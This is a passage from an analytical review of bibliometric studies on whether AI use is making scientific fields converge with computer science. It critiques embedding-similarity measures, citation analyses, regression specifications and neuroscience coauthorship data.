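In eleven fields (the natural sciences, medicine, engineering, economics and psychology), both the AI papers and the other papers moved toward computer science's AI papers. The convergence account predicts this pattern, but only medicine and biology fit that account reasonably well. In medicine the other papers moved about two thirds as far as the AI papers, and in biology a little over half as far. In economics the other papers hardly moved, so it looks more like a field whose AI papers are moving toward computer science without the rest.

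History, political science and mathematics fit the separate-community account best. Their AI papers became more like computer science while their other papers became less like it, and the two groups became less alike. In philosophy, linguistics, art, education and business, AI papers became less like computer science's AI papers than they had been in 1985. This favours retention, most clearly in philosophy, linguistics and art, where the AI papers also became more like the field's other papers.

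In 16 of the 20 fields, AI papers and other papers became less alike. The exceptions were philosophy, linguistics, art and psychology. This is the most direct evidence that the two groups, like oil and water, don't mix. The size of the change varies a good deal between fields, but percentages obscure it because cosine similarity changes slowly when two vectors are nearly parallel. If biology and environmental science had both started at a similarity of 0.97, the angle between the two groups would have grown from 14 to 18 degrees in biology and from 14 to 32 degrees in environmental science.

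Some of the papers in the "other" group use AI without mentioning it in the abstract. *When AI Meets Science* compares abstracts with methods sections and suggests that there are quite a few of these papers. They could pull the group toward computer science and make the whole field appear to be converging, but the effect is probably small. If they made up 5% of the group and read like the papers that do mention AI in the abstract, the group's average similarity to computer science would rise from 0.56 to about 0.57, an increase of under 2%. That is much smaller than the increases of 15% in biology and 25% in medicine.

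### Small numbers in the early years

The table compares two single years, and some fields had few AI papers in 1985. *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) explains the bias this creates. An average based on few papers contains random error in each of its hundreds of entries. Positive and negative errors both add to the measured distance, since distance can't be negative, so two groups with no real difference will look different.

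To show this, Green and colleagues took tweets containing the word "children" and divided them at random, so that the true distance between the groups was zero. The measured distance was above zero, and it was larger when they split the tweets 90 to 10 than when they split them evenly. More data shrank both distances, but the distance for the uneven split was still relatively larger. The split between AI papers and other papers is also very uneven, especially in the 1980s.

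Random error doesn't change the expected numerator of the cosine formula, but it makes the noisy vector longer, which increases the denominator and lowers the score. If two papers from the same group have a typical similarity of 0.5, the centroid of ten such papers will score about 5% too low against any fixed vector, and the centroid of a hundred about 0.5% too low. If historians published only ten AI papers in 1985, the growth in the number of papers would account for about 5 points of the 12.2% increase in history. It would explain very little of the increase in biology, unless biology also started from a handful of papers.

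The same bias makes the drift between a field's AI papers and its other papers more convincing. As AI papers became more numerous, their centroid became less noisy, which alone should have raised the similarity between the two groups, but the similarity fell in 16 fields.

### Computer science also moved

Duede and colleagues compared each year's papers with that same year's AI papers in computer science, so the similarity could change because computer science changed as well as because the field did. For example, if computer science's AI papers are an arrow pointing at 0 degrees and a field's AI papers are an arrow at 60 degrees, their cosine similarity is 0.5. If computer science then turns 20 degrees toward the field and the field stays where it is, the similarity rises to 0.77. The table would show a 53% increase for the field's AI papers, although only computer science had changed.

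AI research itself certainly changed. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) tracked 255 machine-learning techniques through 4.9 million papers published from 1990 to 2025. It found that fuzzy logic, genetic algorithms and data mining lost ground after 2015, while deep learning grew exponentially. Convolutional neural networks, the type behind most image recognition of the 2010s, levelled off and then declined after 2021 as large language models took over. Philosophers were also more familiar with the logical rules used in AI in 1985 than with the trained networks of 2022.

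This makes some of the table's numbers ambiguous. Philosophers' AI papers may have moved away from computer science, or computer scientists may have left behind the logic that the two fields used to share. In medicine, computer scientists may have moved toward medicine themselves. Duede and colleagues similarly attribute the increases among non-AI papers to computer scientists' growing interest in other fields' problems.

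*Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) represents journals as vectors, decade by decade, and finds that physical, health and social science journals have become more distinct from other disciplines over time, while life science journals increasingly blend with others. Biology's movement toward computer science fits this general blending, which may have little to do with AI. Medicine's movement is harder to square with the trend in health journals. If those journals as a whole have been growing more distinct, it seems less likely that ordinary medical papers were becoming more like computer science, and more likely that AI researchers had started to write about patients and scans.

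A crude way to allow for changes in computer science itself is to subtract the change in a field's other papers from the change in its AI papers, because a turn by computer science toward the field's subject matter should raise both. By this measure, AI papers gained 12.5 percentage points on the rest of the field in biology, 18.0 in economics, 21.5 in history and 5.7 in education, and lost 8.6 in philosophy. History's AI papers therefore moved toward computer science more than biology's did, the reverse of their order in the first column of the table. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because the percentages started at different values and computer science may not have moved equally toward both groups.

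A better test would compare every year's papers with the computer science of one fixed year, say 1995, and then repeat the comparison with 2020. Researchers can also test which of two fields is becoming more like the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) did this for papers on AI ethics and AI safety, and found that the safety papers were becoming more like the average ethics paper, rather than the reverse. It also warns that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. That can hardly have affected the figures of Duede and colleagues, which stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared, but anyone who extends them to 2026 will have to account for it.

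### What SPECTER2 treats as similar

The results also depend on what the embedding model has learned to regard as similar. SPECTER2's predecessor, SPECTER, explains the basic idea. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, started from a language model trained on scientific text and trained it further on groups of three papers: a paper Q, a paper P⁺ that Q cites, and a paper P⁻ that Q does not cite. Training minimizes

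$$\max\{d(Q,P^+) - d(Q,P^-) + 1,\; 0\}$$

where d is the distance between two papers' vectors. If the cited paper lies at a distance of 3 and the uncited one at 3.4, the result is 0.6, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce it. The result reaches zero once the uncited paper is at least 1 farther away than the cited one. Some of the uncited papers are random. Others are harder cases, which P⁺ cites but Q does not, so the model has to learn finer distinctions than physics versus poetry.

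After training, the model places new papers using only their titles and abstracts, not their references. But it has learned which words tend to go with which references. A paper whose abstract mentions a convolutional network probably cites computer scientists, so the model tends to place it near their work. A passing mention of a neural network can therefore shift a biology paper toward computer science.

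*Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) reports that about 70% of the older model's training data came from computer science and biomedicine, so it would have been a poor choice for comparing 20 fields. *SciRepEval* (2022) reports that SPECTER2's developers used ten times as much data, from 23 fields. That should make the positions of history or philosophy papers more trustworthy, though they still depend on citations.

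Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, tested how finely SPECTER2 and three other models distinguish papers. Yoo linked 3.58 million papers by citations and shared references, then divided the network into about 73,000 subfields and 329,000 narrower research agendas. For example, one subfield contains studies of a certain type of young star, and its agendas separate the X-ray studies from the ultraviolet ones. Yoo then checked whether each paper's ten nearest neighbours in the embeddings came from the same group. With SPECTER2, 45% of the neighbours belonged to the same subfield but only 15% to the same agenda. That is still hundreds of times better than chance, but SPECTER2 did worst of the four models even though it was trained on citations.

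So the embeddings are much better at detecting a paper's topic than its specific research question. This seriously limits their use in measuring convergence, because if political scientists started asking a computer scientist's questions about elections, SPECTER2 might still place their papers with other papers on elections.

Average positions are at least more dependable than the positions of individual papers. In Treny Ortega's comparison of ten models, two models shared on average only about eight of the 25 papers nearest to a given paper. But the models arranged the averages of the 26 disciplines in much the same way, scoring 0.94 on a measure where values near 1 mean close agreement, compared with 0.63 for randomly mixed groups. Treny Ortega tested whole disciplines, however, and the AI and non-AI papers of one field lie much closer together than physics and medicine do. Nobody has shown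 that ten models would agree on whether those two groups of papers moved apart by 2%.

Centroids also can't show whether all of a field's AI papers moved a little or a few moved a long way. *Extracting Information About Publication Venues Using Citation-Informed Transformers* (Zimmerman, Folkins and Vechtomova, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions of embeddings, using about 60,000 papers published in nine computer science venues between 2015 and 2023. Some venues were indistinguishable, and some were converging. The same method could show whether all of a field's AI papers have shifted slightly or a small group now writes pure computer science. The first result could be consistent with the retention account, while the second would suggest a separate community.

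### The regression behind "oil and water"

Duede and colleagues went further than saying that AI papers had spread and that the two groups had drifted apart. They argued that the two trends belong together, and that AI spreads faster through a field when its AI papers and its other papers pull in opposite directions. They based this on a regression with ubiquity as the outcome. Write A for the similarity of a field's AI papers to computer science's AI papers, N for the similarity of its other papers to them, and I for the similarity between the field's own two groups. The estimated equation is

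$$\text{Ubiquity} = 1.904A + 2.111N - 3.178(A \times N) - 0.548I + \text{a constant for each field}$$

The constants account for any permanent differences between fields, so the regression compares history in 2010 with history in 1990 rather than with physics. The degrees of freedom imply 19 fields, so the team presumably left out computer science, since its AI papers would be compared with themselves and always match perfectly.

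Duede and colleagues read the positive coefficients on A and N as evidence that ubiquity rises when either group becomes more like computer science's AI papers. On that reading, the negative coefficient on A × N means that the effect weakens when both do so at once. But because the equation includes a product term, the coefficient on A, 1.904, is the slope on A only when N is zero. N averages 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so zero is eight standard deviations below the mean.

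The slope on A is 1.904 − 3.178 × N, or about 0.12 at the average N. The slope on N is 2.111 − 3.178 × A, or about −0.15 at the average A of 0.71. Duede and colleagues don't report these slopes, but the slopes follow from their published coefficients and means, and change the interpretation considerably. In a typical field and year, ubiquity is slightly higher when the AI papers more closely resemble computer science and slightly lower when the other papers do.

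Both slopes also change sign within the normal range of the data. The slope on A turns negative once N exceeds 0.60, and the slope on N turns positive once A falls below 0.66. The published table doesn't show whether either slope differs reliably from zero at the average, because that depends on how the errors in the coefficients are related. I think the regression gives no general answer about whether moving toward computer science goes with a wider spread.

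This problem doesn't affect the coefficient on I, because I isn't part of the product. The coefficient is negative, which fits the oil-and-water reading, but small. A one-standard-deviation fall in I (0.03) goes with a rise of 0.016 in ubiquity, less than a fifth of ubiquity's standard deviation of 0.09. Because the regression holds A and N fixed, the coefficient also describes an odd case, in which a field's two groups drift apart while neither changes its similarity to computer science. People who picture oil and water probably imagine the AI papers moving toward computer science while the others stay behind, but that movement is captured by the other coefficients.

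The regression's biggest weakness is that it has no year effects, which would remove changes shared by all fields in a given year. Ubiquity rose in every field between 1985 and 2022, while the similarity between AI papers and other papers fell in most. Any two quantities with steady trends will be associated over time, even if they are unrelated. The price of computer memory also fell over those years, for example, and would probably have predicted ubiquity very well. With year effects, the regression would test whether AI spread faster in the fields where similarity fell faster. Without them, it can't distinguish that pattern from two worldwide trends that happened at the same time.

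The similarities explain only 12% of the variation in ubiquity within fields over time. Ubiquity rose in almost every field, so a linear time trend might well have explained more.

AI papers appear in more journals than before, and in most fields they have become less like the papers around them. A better test is needed to show whether the spread depends on this growing difference.

### Techniques and standards of evidence

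Méndez Isla and colleagues cite Duede and colleagues as showing that AI homogenizes research toward the style of computer science. This overstates the result, since AI papers in five fields moved away from it. But their own study addresses what a field accepts as a good result, which embeddings mostly don't capture.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman distinguished two cultures of data analysis. In one, researchers want a model they can interpret, such as a regression that estimates how much smoking raises the risk of a disease. In the other, they want accurate predictions, even if nobody can follow how the model makes them. Méndez Isla and colleagues used this distinction to label linear and logistic regression as inference, and deep learning and methods that combine many simpler models as prediction. If medical researchers moved from inference to prediction, they would be adopting a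 standard closer to scoring well on a benchmark than to explaining a cause, regardless of how their abstracts read.

Averaged over the whole period, papers on deep learning and neural networks are close to computer science, as expected, and papers on logistic regression are close to medicine. Since about 2016, linear and logistic regression have made up a shrinking share of the papers in the collection. Méndez Isla and colleagues say the decline is especially sharp in the health, life and social sciences, and conclude that prediction is displacing inference in fields that used to insist on interpretable models. If that's right, it's the best evidence for convergence in this area, because it concerns standards rather than vocabulary.

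There are reasons to doubt the word "displacing". The collection consists of papers that name at least one of the 255 techniques, so when the number of deep-learning papers rises rapidly, the share of everything else falls, even if researchers run as many logistic regressions as ever. To correct for this, the team compared the growth of each technique with the growth of the whole domain. But their measure compares growth in a technique's *share of the machine-learning papers* with growth in the domain's *total output*. Suppose that machine-learning papers grow by 20% in a year, the domain grows by 5%, and logistic regression's share of the machine-learning papers shrinks by 5%. The number of papers with logistic regression has then grown by 14%, much faster than the domain, but the measure is 0.90, below the value of 1 that is supposed to indicate equal growth.

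The evidence for the social sciences is also mixed. Méndez Isla and colleagues compared the periods before and after 2015 in each field. Linear and logistic regression held steady or became slightly more common in the social sciences, business, economics and the humanities, and became less common in medicine, engineering and agriculture. The case for a shift in standards is therefore stronger in medicine than in economics. But even in medicine, authors may have stopped naming logistic regression in abstracts because readers take it for granted.

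Méndez Isla and colleagues distinguish the growth of deep learning from a second wave that began after 2022. Researchers who trained a convolutional network on their own data could describe the procedure in a methods section, and others could in principle repeat it. With a commercial language model, researchers control only the prompt, while the company chooses the training data and can change the model at any time. A historian or sociologist can use such a model without learning how to train a network, and may have little reason to write about one. Abstracts could then look less like computer science even as the research depends more on systems that researchers can't inspect.

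## Which fields AI papers cite, and which fields cite them

A paper's wording shows how its authors describe their work, while its reference list shows whose work they used or felt obliged to acknowledge. Two oncologists could write nearly identical abstracts about finding tumours with a neural network, but one might cite forty clinical studies and a single paper for the software, while the other might cite twenty papers on computer vision. Later papers citing each one would show whether its readers are mostly doctors or computer scientists.

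### Citations to computer science

Almost 75% of works that use AI cite at least one computer science paper, compared with under 30% of other works, according to *When AI Meets Science*. The gap is above 40 percentage points in nearly every field except computer science. Both groups are about equally likely, at slightly over 75%, to cite a paper from an outside field other than computer science. In a few health fields, such as cardiology and surgery, AI works seem to cite these other outside fields more often than non-AI works do.

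These percentages come from a quasi-Poisson regression, not a simple count. Let y be 1 if a work cites at least one computer science paper and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, the model is

$$E(y) = \mu = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \text{controls}), \qquad \text{Var}(y) = \phi\mu$$

Because the model is exponential, using AI multiplies the expected share by a fixed factor, e^β₁. If β₁ were 0.92, the factor would be about 2.5, and a share of 30% would rise to 75%. An ordinary Poisson model sets φ to 1, which suits counts such as weekly accidents. A yes-or-no outcome varies less, so the quasi-Poisson model estimates φ from the data to get the margins of error right. With about 143 million works, those margins are tiny either way, and the choice of controls matters much more.

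Castro-Torres and colleagues controlled for publication type, period and language, but not for the length of the reference list, and a longer list gives a paper more chances to cite computer science. If each reference had a 1% chance of being a computer science paper, a paper with 30 references would have a 26% chance of citing at least one, and it would need about 138 references to reach 75%. Longer lists therefore can't plausibly explain the gap. But if the chance per reference were 4.5%, a paper with 30 references would reach 75%, and that amounts to only one extra computer science reference per paper.

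The 75% figure counts a paper with one computer science reference the same as a paper with twenty, so it could reflect either a thin or a close connection to computer science.

Differences between specialties are harder to rule out as an explanation. Medical researchers who analyse scans probably cite computer science more than those who study hospital infections, whether or not they use AI. If AI is also more common in work on scans, some of the gap in computer science citations between AI papers and other papers is due to specialty.

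The equal figures for other outside fields have a similar weakness. A biologist who takes up AI could cut her citations to physics from ten to two and still count as citing an outside field. So the figures can't show whether AI papers cite computer science in addition to other outside fields or partly in place of them.

### Crediting a tool or building on an idea

Some citations to computer science only credit software. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the most-cited papers from 13 leading AI conferences. The top five in machine learning include the paper that introduced PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, with 7,370 citations. The top five in natural language processing include the paper on Transformers, a library of ready-made language models, with 5,919. Many of those citations come from computer scientists,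 so the list doesn't show what share of other fields' citations to computer science are for software.

A chemist may cite the PyTorch paper for much the same reason that she names the maker of her spectrometer. Her laboratory can't do its work without software from computer science, but her questions and standards of evidence can still be those of chemistry. A stronger sign that chemistry is becoming more like computer science would be chemists citing computer scientists to explain why a question matters or what counts as a good answer.

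Castro-Torres and colleagues didn't sort citations by purpose. That would require reading the sentences around each citation, or at least recording whether it appears in the methods section or the introduction. A cruder approach is to measure what share of a paper's references are to AI papers.

### How citation returns differ by field

Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) took this approach in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, using 12.8 million papers from 2000 to 2024, all outside computer science. The papers came from 360 institutions with a sustained record in AI research, so the results may not hold for universities without one. They recorded whether each paper cites any AI research and what share of its references are to AI.

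Among papers that cite AI, the median share of references that go to AI work is low, though a small minority have a much higher share. Most of these authors seem to cite a few AI sources for a method and otherwise cite other literature, as the retention account predicts. Mathematicians cite AI most often, followed by geologists and psychologists, while researchers in medicine, chemistry and materials science cite it much less. The figure for medicine may be too low, because Tan and colleagues counted only papers in OpenAlex's "Artificial Intelligence" subfield, and OpenAlex has a separate subfield for computer vision, which doctors use to read scans.

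Tan and colleagues then asked whether AI references go with more citations in the five years after publication. They controlled for the number of references, the size of the team, the number of institutions, the first author's earlier record, and the paper's year, field and type. Papers with at least one AI reference received about 6.5% more citations. That advantage disappears once the model also includes the share of AI references and allows its effect to level off. If s is the share, the model multiplies expected citations by

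$$\exp(1.321s - 1.180s^2)$$

A paper with 10% of its references to AI papers would receive about 13% more citations than one with none. The advantage peaks at about 45%, when 56% of the references are to AI papers, and then shrinks.

These averages combine fields with very different results. In engineering, philosophy and sociology, papers with at least one AI reference received more citations than similar papers without one, but in several other fields they received fewer. A higher share of AI references was associated with more citations in many fields, but with fewer in engineering, economics and materials science.

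Tan and colleagues describe disciplines as filters because researchers judge borrowed knowledge by their own field's standards of relevance and legitimacy. The same AI reference can therefore help a paper in one field and hurt it in another. If economists pay less attention to a paper the more it draws on AI, that suggests economics is keeping its own standards rather than adopting those of computer science.

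The citations come from every field, not just the author's own, which weakens this interpretation. A philosophy paper on language models may get its extra citations from computer scientists. Philosophy papers tend to receive few citations, so a handful from a much larger field could produce a big percentage increase without any change in what philosophers value. A proper test of the filter idea would count citations from inside the field separately. Referees also do much of the filtering before publication, and the papers they reject never enter the data.

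When a field absorbs an AI method, its members may stop citing the source. Tan and colleagues measure this with a score for each paper. Suppose a biologist adapts a neural network and cites the AI papers behind it. Later papers may cite only her paper, only the AI papers, or both. Her score is the number that cite only her paper minus the number that cite both, divided by the total of all three groups. If 60 papers cite only hers, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the AI papers, the score is (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.2. A higher score means that later papers more often cite hers in place of its AI sources. Papers from leading AI institutions replace their sources in this way more often than other papers do.

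Citations to computer science could therefore fall in a field while its members use AI more than ever.

### Who reads a field's AI papers

If a field's AI researchers form a separate community, the rest of the field should seldom cite their papers. In *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, Gao and Wang (2024) compared papers that mention AI terms with other papers in the same discipline. In 18 of 19 disciplines, the AI papers were more likely to be among the 5% most cited for their field and year, on average by a factor of 1.8. An isolated group would be unlikely to produce this result unless it was large and its members mostly cited one another.

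The AI papers also received a larger share of their citations from outside their discipline, but only in 11 of the 19 disciplines and by an average of 7%. For example, if ordinary papers got 40% of their citations from outside, AI papers would get about 43%. Gao and Wang's data end in 2019, and this measure counts a citation from computer science the same as one from any other outside field.

A wide readership can change over time, and its members may not form a community. In neuroscience, Fontaine found that the range of topics among papers citing AI work rose and fell repeatedly between the 1970s and the 1990s. Hao and colleagues found 22% less engagement among papers that followed up on AI research.

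### What AI researchers cite

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed AI's references from 1950 onwards and found a long movement away from citing other disciplines, the opposite of what would be expected if AI and those disciplines were growing together. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while recent ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The team's project summary, *evolution of AI*, also mentions a diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science.

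Citations to AI from other fields, including the social sciences, didn't keep pace with AI's growing output, though they didn't necessarily fall. For example, if AI's share of all papers doubles while social scientists' references to AI increase by half, social scientists cite AI more than before, but less relative to its share of papers.

In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank and colleagues suggest two reasons: AI researchers increasingly publish at specialist conferences rather than in journals, and companies do more of the research. Frank explains that social scientists are less likely to cite AI papers by industry authors, and he worries that the social effects of new systems may go unnoticed until after companies deploy them. The study appeared in February 2019, so it covers little of the rapid growth in social scientists' use of AI that began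 around 2016.

The most detailed figures are for natural language processing, a field closely related to linguistics. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined about 77,000 papers in the field and the 3.1 million citations those papers made. The share of citations going to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%.

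Wahle and colleagues summarize the trend with a diversity index. If p_f is the share of citations that go to field f, the index is

$$1 - \sum_f p_f^2$$

The index of citation diversity equals 0 when every citation goes to one field, and rises as citations spread more evenly across fields. If 83% go to one field, the index can't exceed 0.31. For language-processing research, it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, while the average for all 23 fields in the study slowly rose.

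Part of this change is to be expected as a young field grows. In 1980 there were few language-processing papers to cite, and only 5% of the field's citations went to its own papers. That share was 40% by 2020, and in 2022 it reached the average for all fields.

In 1990, probably about 12% of the citations in language-processing papers went to other language-processing papers, most of which presumably count as computer science. By a rough calculation, leaving these out, computer science's share of the remaining citations would have risen from about 48% in 1990 to about 72% in 2020. Language-processing researchers therefore came to cite proportionally more work from the rest of computer science, as well as more of one another's.

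Before 2000, the field's highly cited papers generally drew on a wider range of disciplines than its less cited ones, but in the 2010s they drew on a narrower range. The best-known recent papers, which students may imitate when learning to write their own, contain little linguistics.

As the share of references to fields outside computer science shrank, linguistics fell from 60% of those references in 2000 to 27% in 2020, while the shares of mathematics and psychology rose. The rise in psychology doesn't necessarily contradict the decline that Frank and colleagues describe, because psychology's share grew within a shrinking portion of all references, and their study covers all of AI over a much longer period.

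*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at psychology. Of 3,962 papers on language models from seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, 1,006 (about 25%) cited at least one psychology paper. By the same generous standard, almost 75% of AI works cite computer science. The comparison is loose because many papers on language models don't need psychology, whereas researchers who borrow a method normally have a source to credit. The study also left out psychology papers that Semantic Scholar labels as computer science too, which lowers the count.

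AI researchers can cite psychology as superficially as a chemist cites PyTorch. Jiang and colleagues warn that "attention" means different things in psychology and in language models. A researcher might also apply a theory of human motivation to a machine and ignore the upbringing and experience that the theory assumes.

More recent evidence on AI as a whole doesn't clearly show the field opening up to other disciplines. Li and colleagues studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 in five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, and web search and information retrieval. They used Shannon entropy to measure directly how widely citations spread across disciplines, and it stayed largely unchanged, both for the work these papers cite and for the work that cites them. Their summary nevertheless describes a growing reliance on other disciplines.

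The claim of growing openness rests partly on a comparison of the actual number of citations between subfields with the number expected from their sizes. General AI's citations to itself fell from 2.0 times the expected number to 0.4 times, but computer vision's rose from 4.1 times to 6.2 times. Even where researchers cite their own subfield less, they may just be citing other parts of AI more.

AI's subfields cite different outside fields. About 30% of machine learning's outside citations go to statistical disciplines, while those of language-processing papers go mainly to linguistics and psychology. Computer vision appears to rely on engineering, including aerospace engineering, but OpenAlex may well classify papers on robot navigation as aerospace, which makes its labels look doubtful. Some of the apparent exchange with other disciplines could be AI researchers citing AI research that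 OpenAlex labels as another field.

### An uneven exchange

Researchers in other fields who use AI usually cite computer science, but AI researchers mostly cite computer science rather than those fields. Even language-processing research is cited mainly by computer scientists, who accounted for about 64% of its citations in 1990 and 81% in 2020.

An uneven exchange of citations is to be expected when many fields borrow a tool from one source, as they did with the ultracentrifuge, so it is not in itself evidence of convergence.

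The typical AI paper's citations fit retention best, because AI makes up only a small share of its references. The minority of papers with mostly AI references could belong to a separate community, particularly in economics and materials science, where heavy reliance on AI is associated with fewer citations. Convergence requires that researchers who don't use AI also begin to cite more computer science. Castro-Torres and colleagues put the share of these researchers' citations that go to computer science below 30%, but they give a single figure for roughly two decades, so it is unclear whether the share has been rising.

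## Who brings AI into a field, and what skills they need

A biologist can bring AI into her research by learning to train neural networks herself or by recruiting a computer scientist, and the resulting papers can have identical reference lists. The choice matters because a biologist who learns the technique will probably still judge results as biologists do, while a computer scientist may bring the standards of computer science.

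### Neuroscience from 1970 to 2019

The most detailed study of a single field, by Fontaine and colleagues, covers fifty years of neuroscience. They collected papers from 421 journals and kept those with at least ten references and ten citations. Of these, 26,374 had an AI term in the title or abstract and 829,317 did not. AI papers made up 3% of the total over the whole period, but their share had reached about 10% by the end.

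For each year, Fontaine and colleagues ranked disciplines by how often the AI papers cited them, and made a separate ranking for the other papers. They made a second pair of rankings for the disciplines that cited the neuroscience papers, using only citations from the first year or so after publication. They counted a discipline as common ground if its ranks for the AI papers and the other papers stayed within about ten places of each other.

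The disciplines that ranked similarly in the references of the AI papers and the other papers were mostly medical and biological, including biochemistry, physiology, clinical neurology and psychiatry. Computer science, engineering, physics and statistics ranked much higher for the AI papers. This gap narrowed until the late 1980s, then widened. Computer science gradually came to dominate the AI papers' references, while physiology, one of the disciplines on which neuroscience was founded, fell in their ranking from the 2000s. Many of the same technical disciplines also cited the AI papers unusually often.

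Yet the overall similarity between the two rankings rose almost steadily from 1970. Part of the explanation may be that the early rankings were unstable. In 1970 the AI papers' ranking of cited disciplines was only about 50% similar to their own ranking from the year before, compared with about 90% by 2015–2017. A list that changes so much from year to year can't closely match any other list, so the similarity would have risen as AI papers became more numerous and their ranking steadied, even if researchers' reading habits had stayed the same. The movement of particular disciplines is therefore better evidence than the overall score. The rankings also don't show each discipline's share of the references, so computer science could rank first with a fifth of them or with half.

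### Occasional users and specialists

To find out who wrote the AI papers, Fontaine and colleagues looked up everything the neuroscience authors had published, in any field, and calculated the share of each author's papers that involved AI. They left out people with fewer than three papers.

| AI share of an author's papers | Number of authors | Authors whose career includes neuroscience, clinical neurology or neuroimaging journals |
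|---|---|---|
| None | 697,749 | 77% |
| Under half | 182,925 | 78% |
| Half or more, but not all | 4,977 | 45% |
| All | 423 | 42% |

Of the authors with an AI paper, 97% are in the second row. They started in the same disciplines as colleagues who never published on AI, and later published in much the same places. The 5,400 specialists in the last two rows mostly began in computer science and engineering. From around 1990, some began their careers publishing in journals that belonged to both computer science and neuroscience, so hybrid training was starting to appear.

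Both groups may be less meaningful than they look. In neuroscience, "neural network" can mean a network of living cells, so a search for AI terms may pick up papers that have nothing to do with computing. Such papers could have put many ordinary neuroscientists in the second row, which would help explain why that row resembles the first so closely.

More than half of the specialists never published in a journal that Web of Science labels as neuroscience, clinical neurology or neuroimaging. The study's choice of journals probably explains this. Fontaine and colleagues added journals that only a second database, SCImago, classed as neuroscience. The final list includes *Evolutionary Intelligence*, which is about a family of optimization methods and has the highest share of AI papers of all 421 journals. Some of the "entrants from technical fields" may therefore be computer scientists who never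 entered neuroscience.

The same doubt applies to the journals. Only 23 of the 421 journals had AI in more than 10% of their papers, and they published 32.7% of all the AI papers. Authors with a high share of AI papers tended to publish in journals that also had a high share. Fontaine and colleagues interpret this as a specialist community with its own journals, several of them founded between 1987 and 1994, when AI was out of favour elsewhere. But about two thirds of the AI papers appeared in the other 398 journals, where most neuroscientists could come across them.

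### How isolated the AI authors were

Fontaine and colleagues then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, which gave a network of 871,282 people and 7.4 million links. They counted the links between authors with at least one AI paper and authors with none, and compared the count with 100 random networks in which everyone kept the same number of links but had different partners. The score is

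$$z = \frac{\text{observed links} - \text{average links in the random networks}}{\text{standard deviation across the random networks}}$$

The score was negative throughout, meaning that the two groups worked together less than expected by chance. It fell until the 1990s, then faster until 2015, and has partly recovered since. Within the AI group, the specialists also collaborated more with one another than with the occasional users.

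However, the study's definition of the groups guarantees some isolation. Anyone who co-authors an AI paper is counted in the AI group. A paper with eight authors that mentions machine learning therefore creates 28 links inside the group and none to the outside, even if seven of the eight are clinicians who never used the software. Only papers without AI terms can link the two groups. As AI papers became more common, this alone would have lowered the score.

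The score also depends on the size of the network. Suppose links between the groups are always 10% below the expected number, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. The score would be about −3 with 1,000 expected links and about −32 with 100,000, although the groups would be no more isolated. The formula in the paper leaves out the square root that turns a variance into a standard deviation. If the calculation left it out too, this problem largely disappears. The recovery after 2015 is similarly doubtful, because the database is incomplete after 2017 and recent papers had less time to collect the ten citations they needed.

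A fairer test would be to check, using only the papers without AI terms, whether people who have published on AI elsewhere still coauthor with ordinary neuroscientists. Until someone does that, the growing isolation is plausible but not established.

Fontaine and colleagues conclude that AI "didn't really challenge" the disciplinary orientations of neuroscience. AI papers were a small part of the field, the other papers kept drawing on biology and medicine, and most of the specialists went on publishing in their original disciplines. This conclusion is more convincing because the method can detect when a technology changes what researchers across a field read. Radiology and neuroimaging rose in the rankings for both AI papers and other papers from about 1995, as brain scanners spread. The method found no such change from AI up to 2019.

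### The collaborators of first-time users

Neuroscience has unusually old ties to AI, so other fields may recruit their AI users differently. Bianchini and colleagues studied scientists who had never published in a computer science journal and whose first AI paper appeared between 2012 and 2020. They matched each of 23,918 such scientists with one who never published on AI. Both had started in the same field in the same year, and both published in the same field in the year the AI user's first AI paper appeared. Matching controls for whatever the two have in common, including the AI techniques available to their field at the time.

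If h stands for a scientist's characteristics, such as the number of past collaborators of each type, and β for the weights that the regression estimates, the probability that scientist i is the adopter in the pair is

$$\frac{\exp(\beta h_i)}{\exp(\beta h_i) + \exp(\beta h_j)}$$

Collaborators mattered more than the scientist's own record or institution. Scientists with twice as many past collaborators experienced in AI had about 71% higher odds of adopting it, and those with twice as many collaborators who were publishing for the first time had about 43% higher odds. For collaborators with a computer science paper, the increase was only about 9%. These figures come from the regression's coefficients. Because the regression uses logarithms, doubling a characteristic multiplies the odds of adoption by 2 to the power of its coefficient. Bianchini and colleagues report much larger effects,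 such as 130% higher odds for 10% more AI-experienced collaborators, but with logged variables that coefficient implies about 8%.

In the regression, having more collaborators without computing or AI experience sharply lowers the odds of adopting AI, although adopters had slightly more of these collaborators on average (156 against 147). The regression holds the other types of collaborator fixed, so it compares scientists who know equally many AI users but have different numbers of other colleagues. The mix of collaborators seems to matter more than the number.

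Bianchini and colleagues explain this by "about-knowledge", a rough idea of what another field can do and how its members work. A chemist who doesn't know how to train a neural network can still realize that one might rank her candidate molecules, as long as she knows somebody who has tried something similar. On this view, the first skill a field needs is modest, and people can pick it up through casual contact.

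But contacts can also supply labour. Bianchini and colleagues compared AI and non-AI papers that the same scientist published in the same year. The AI papers averaged 11.65 authors and the others 10.73. Both averaged 8.53 authors without a computer science paper, so the typical adopter seems to have added a computer scientist to an otherwise ordinary team.

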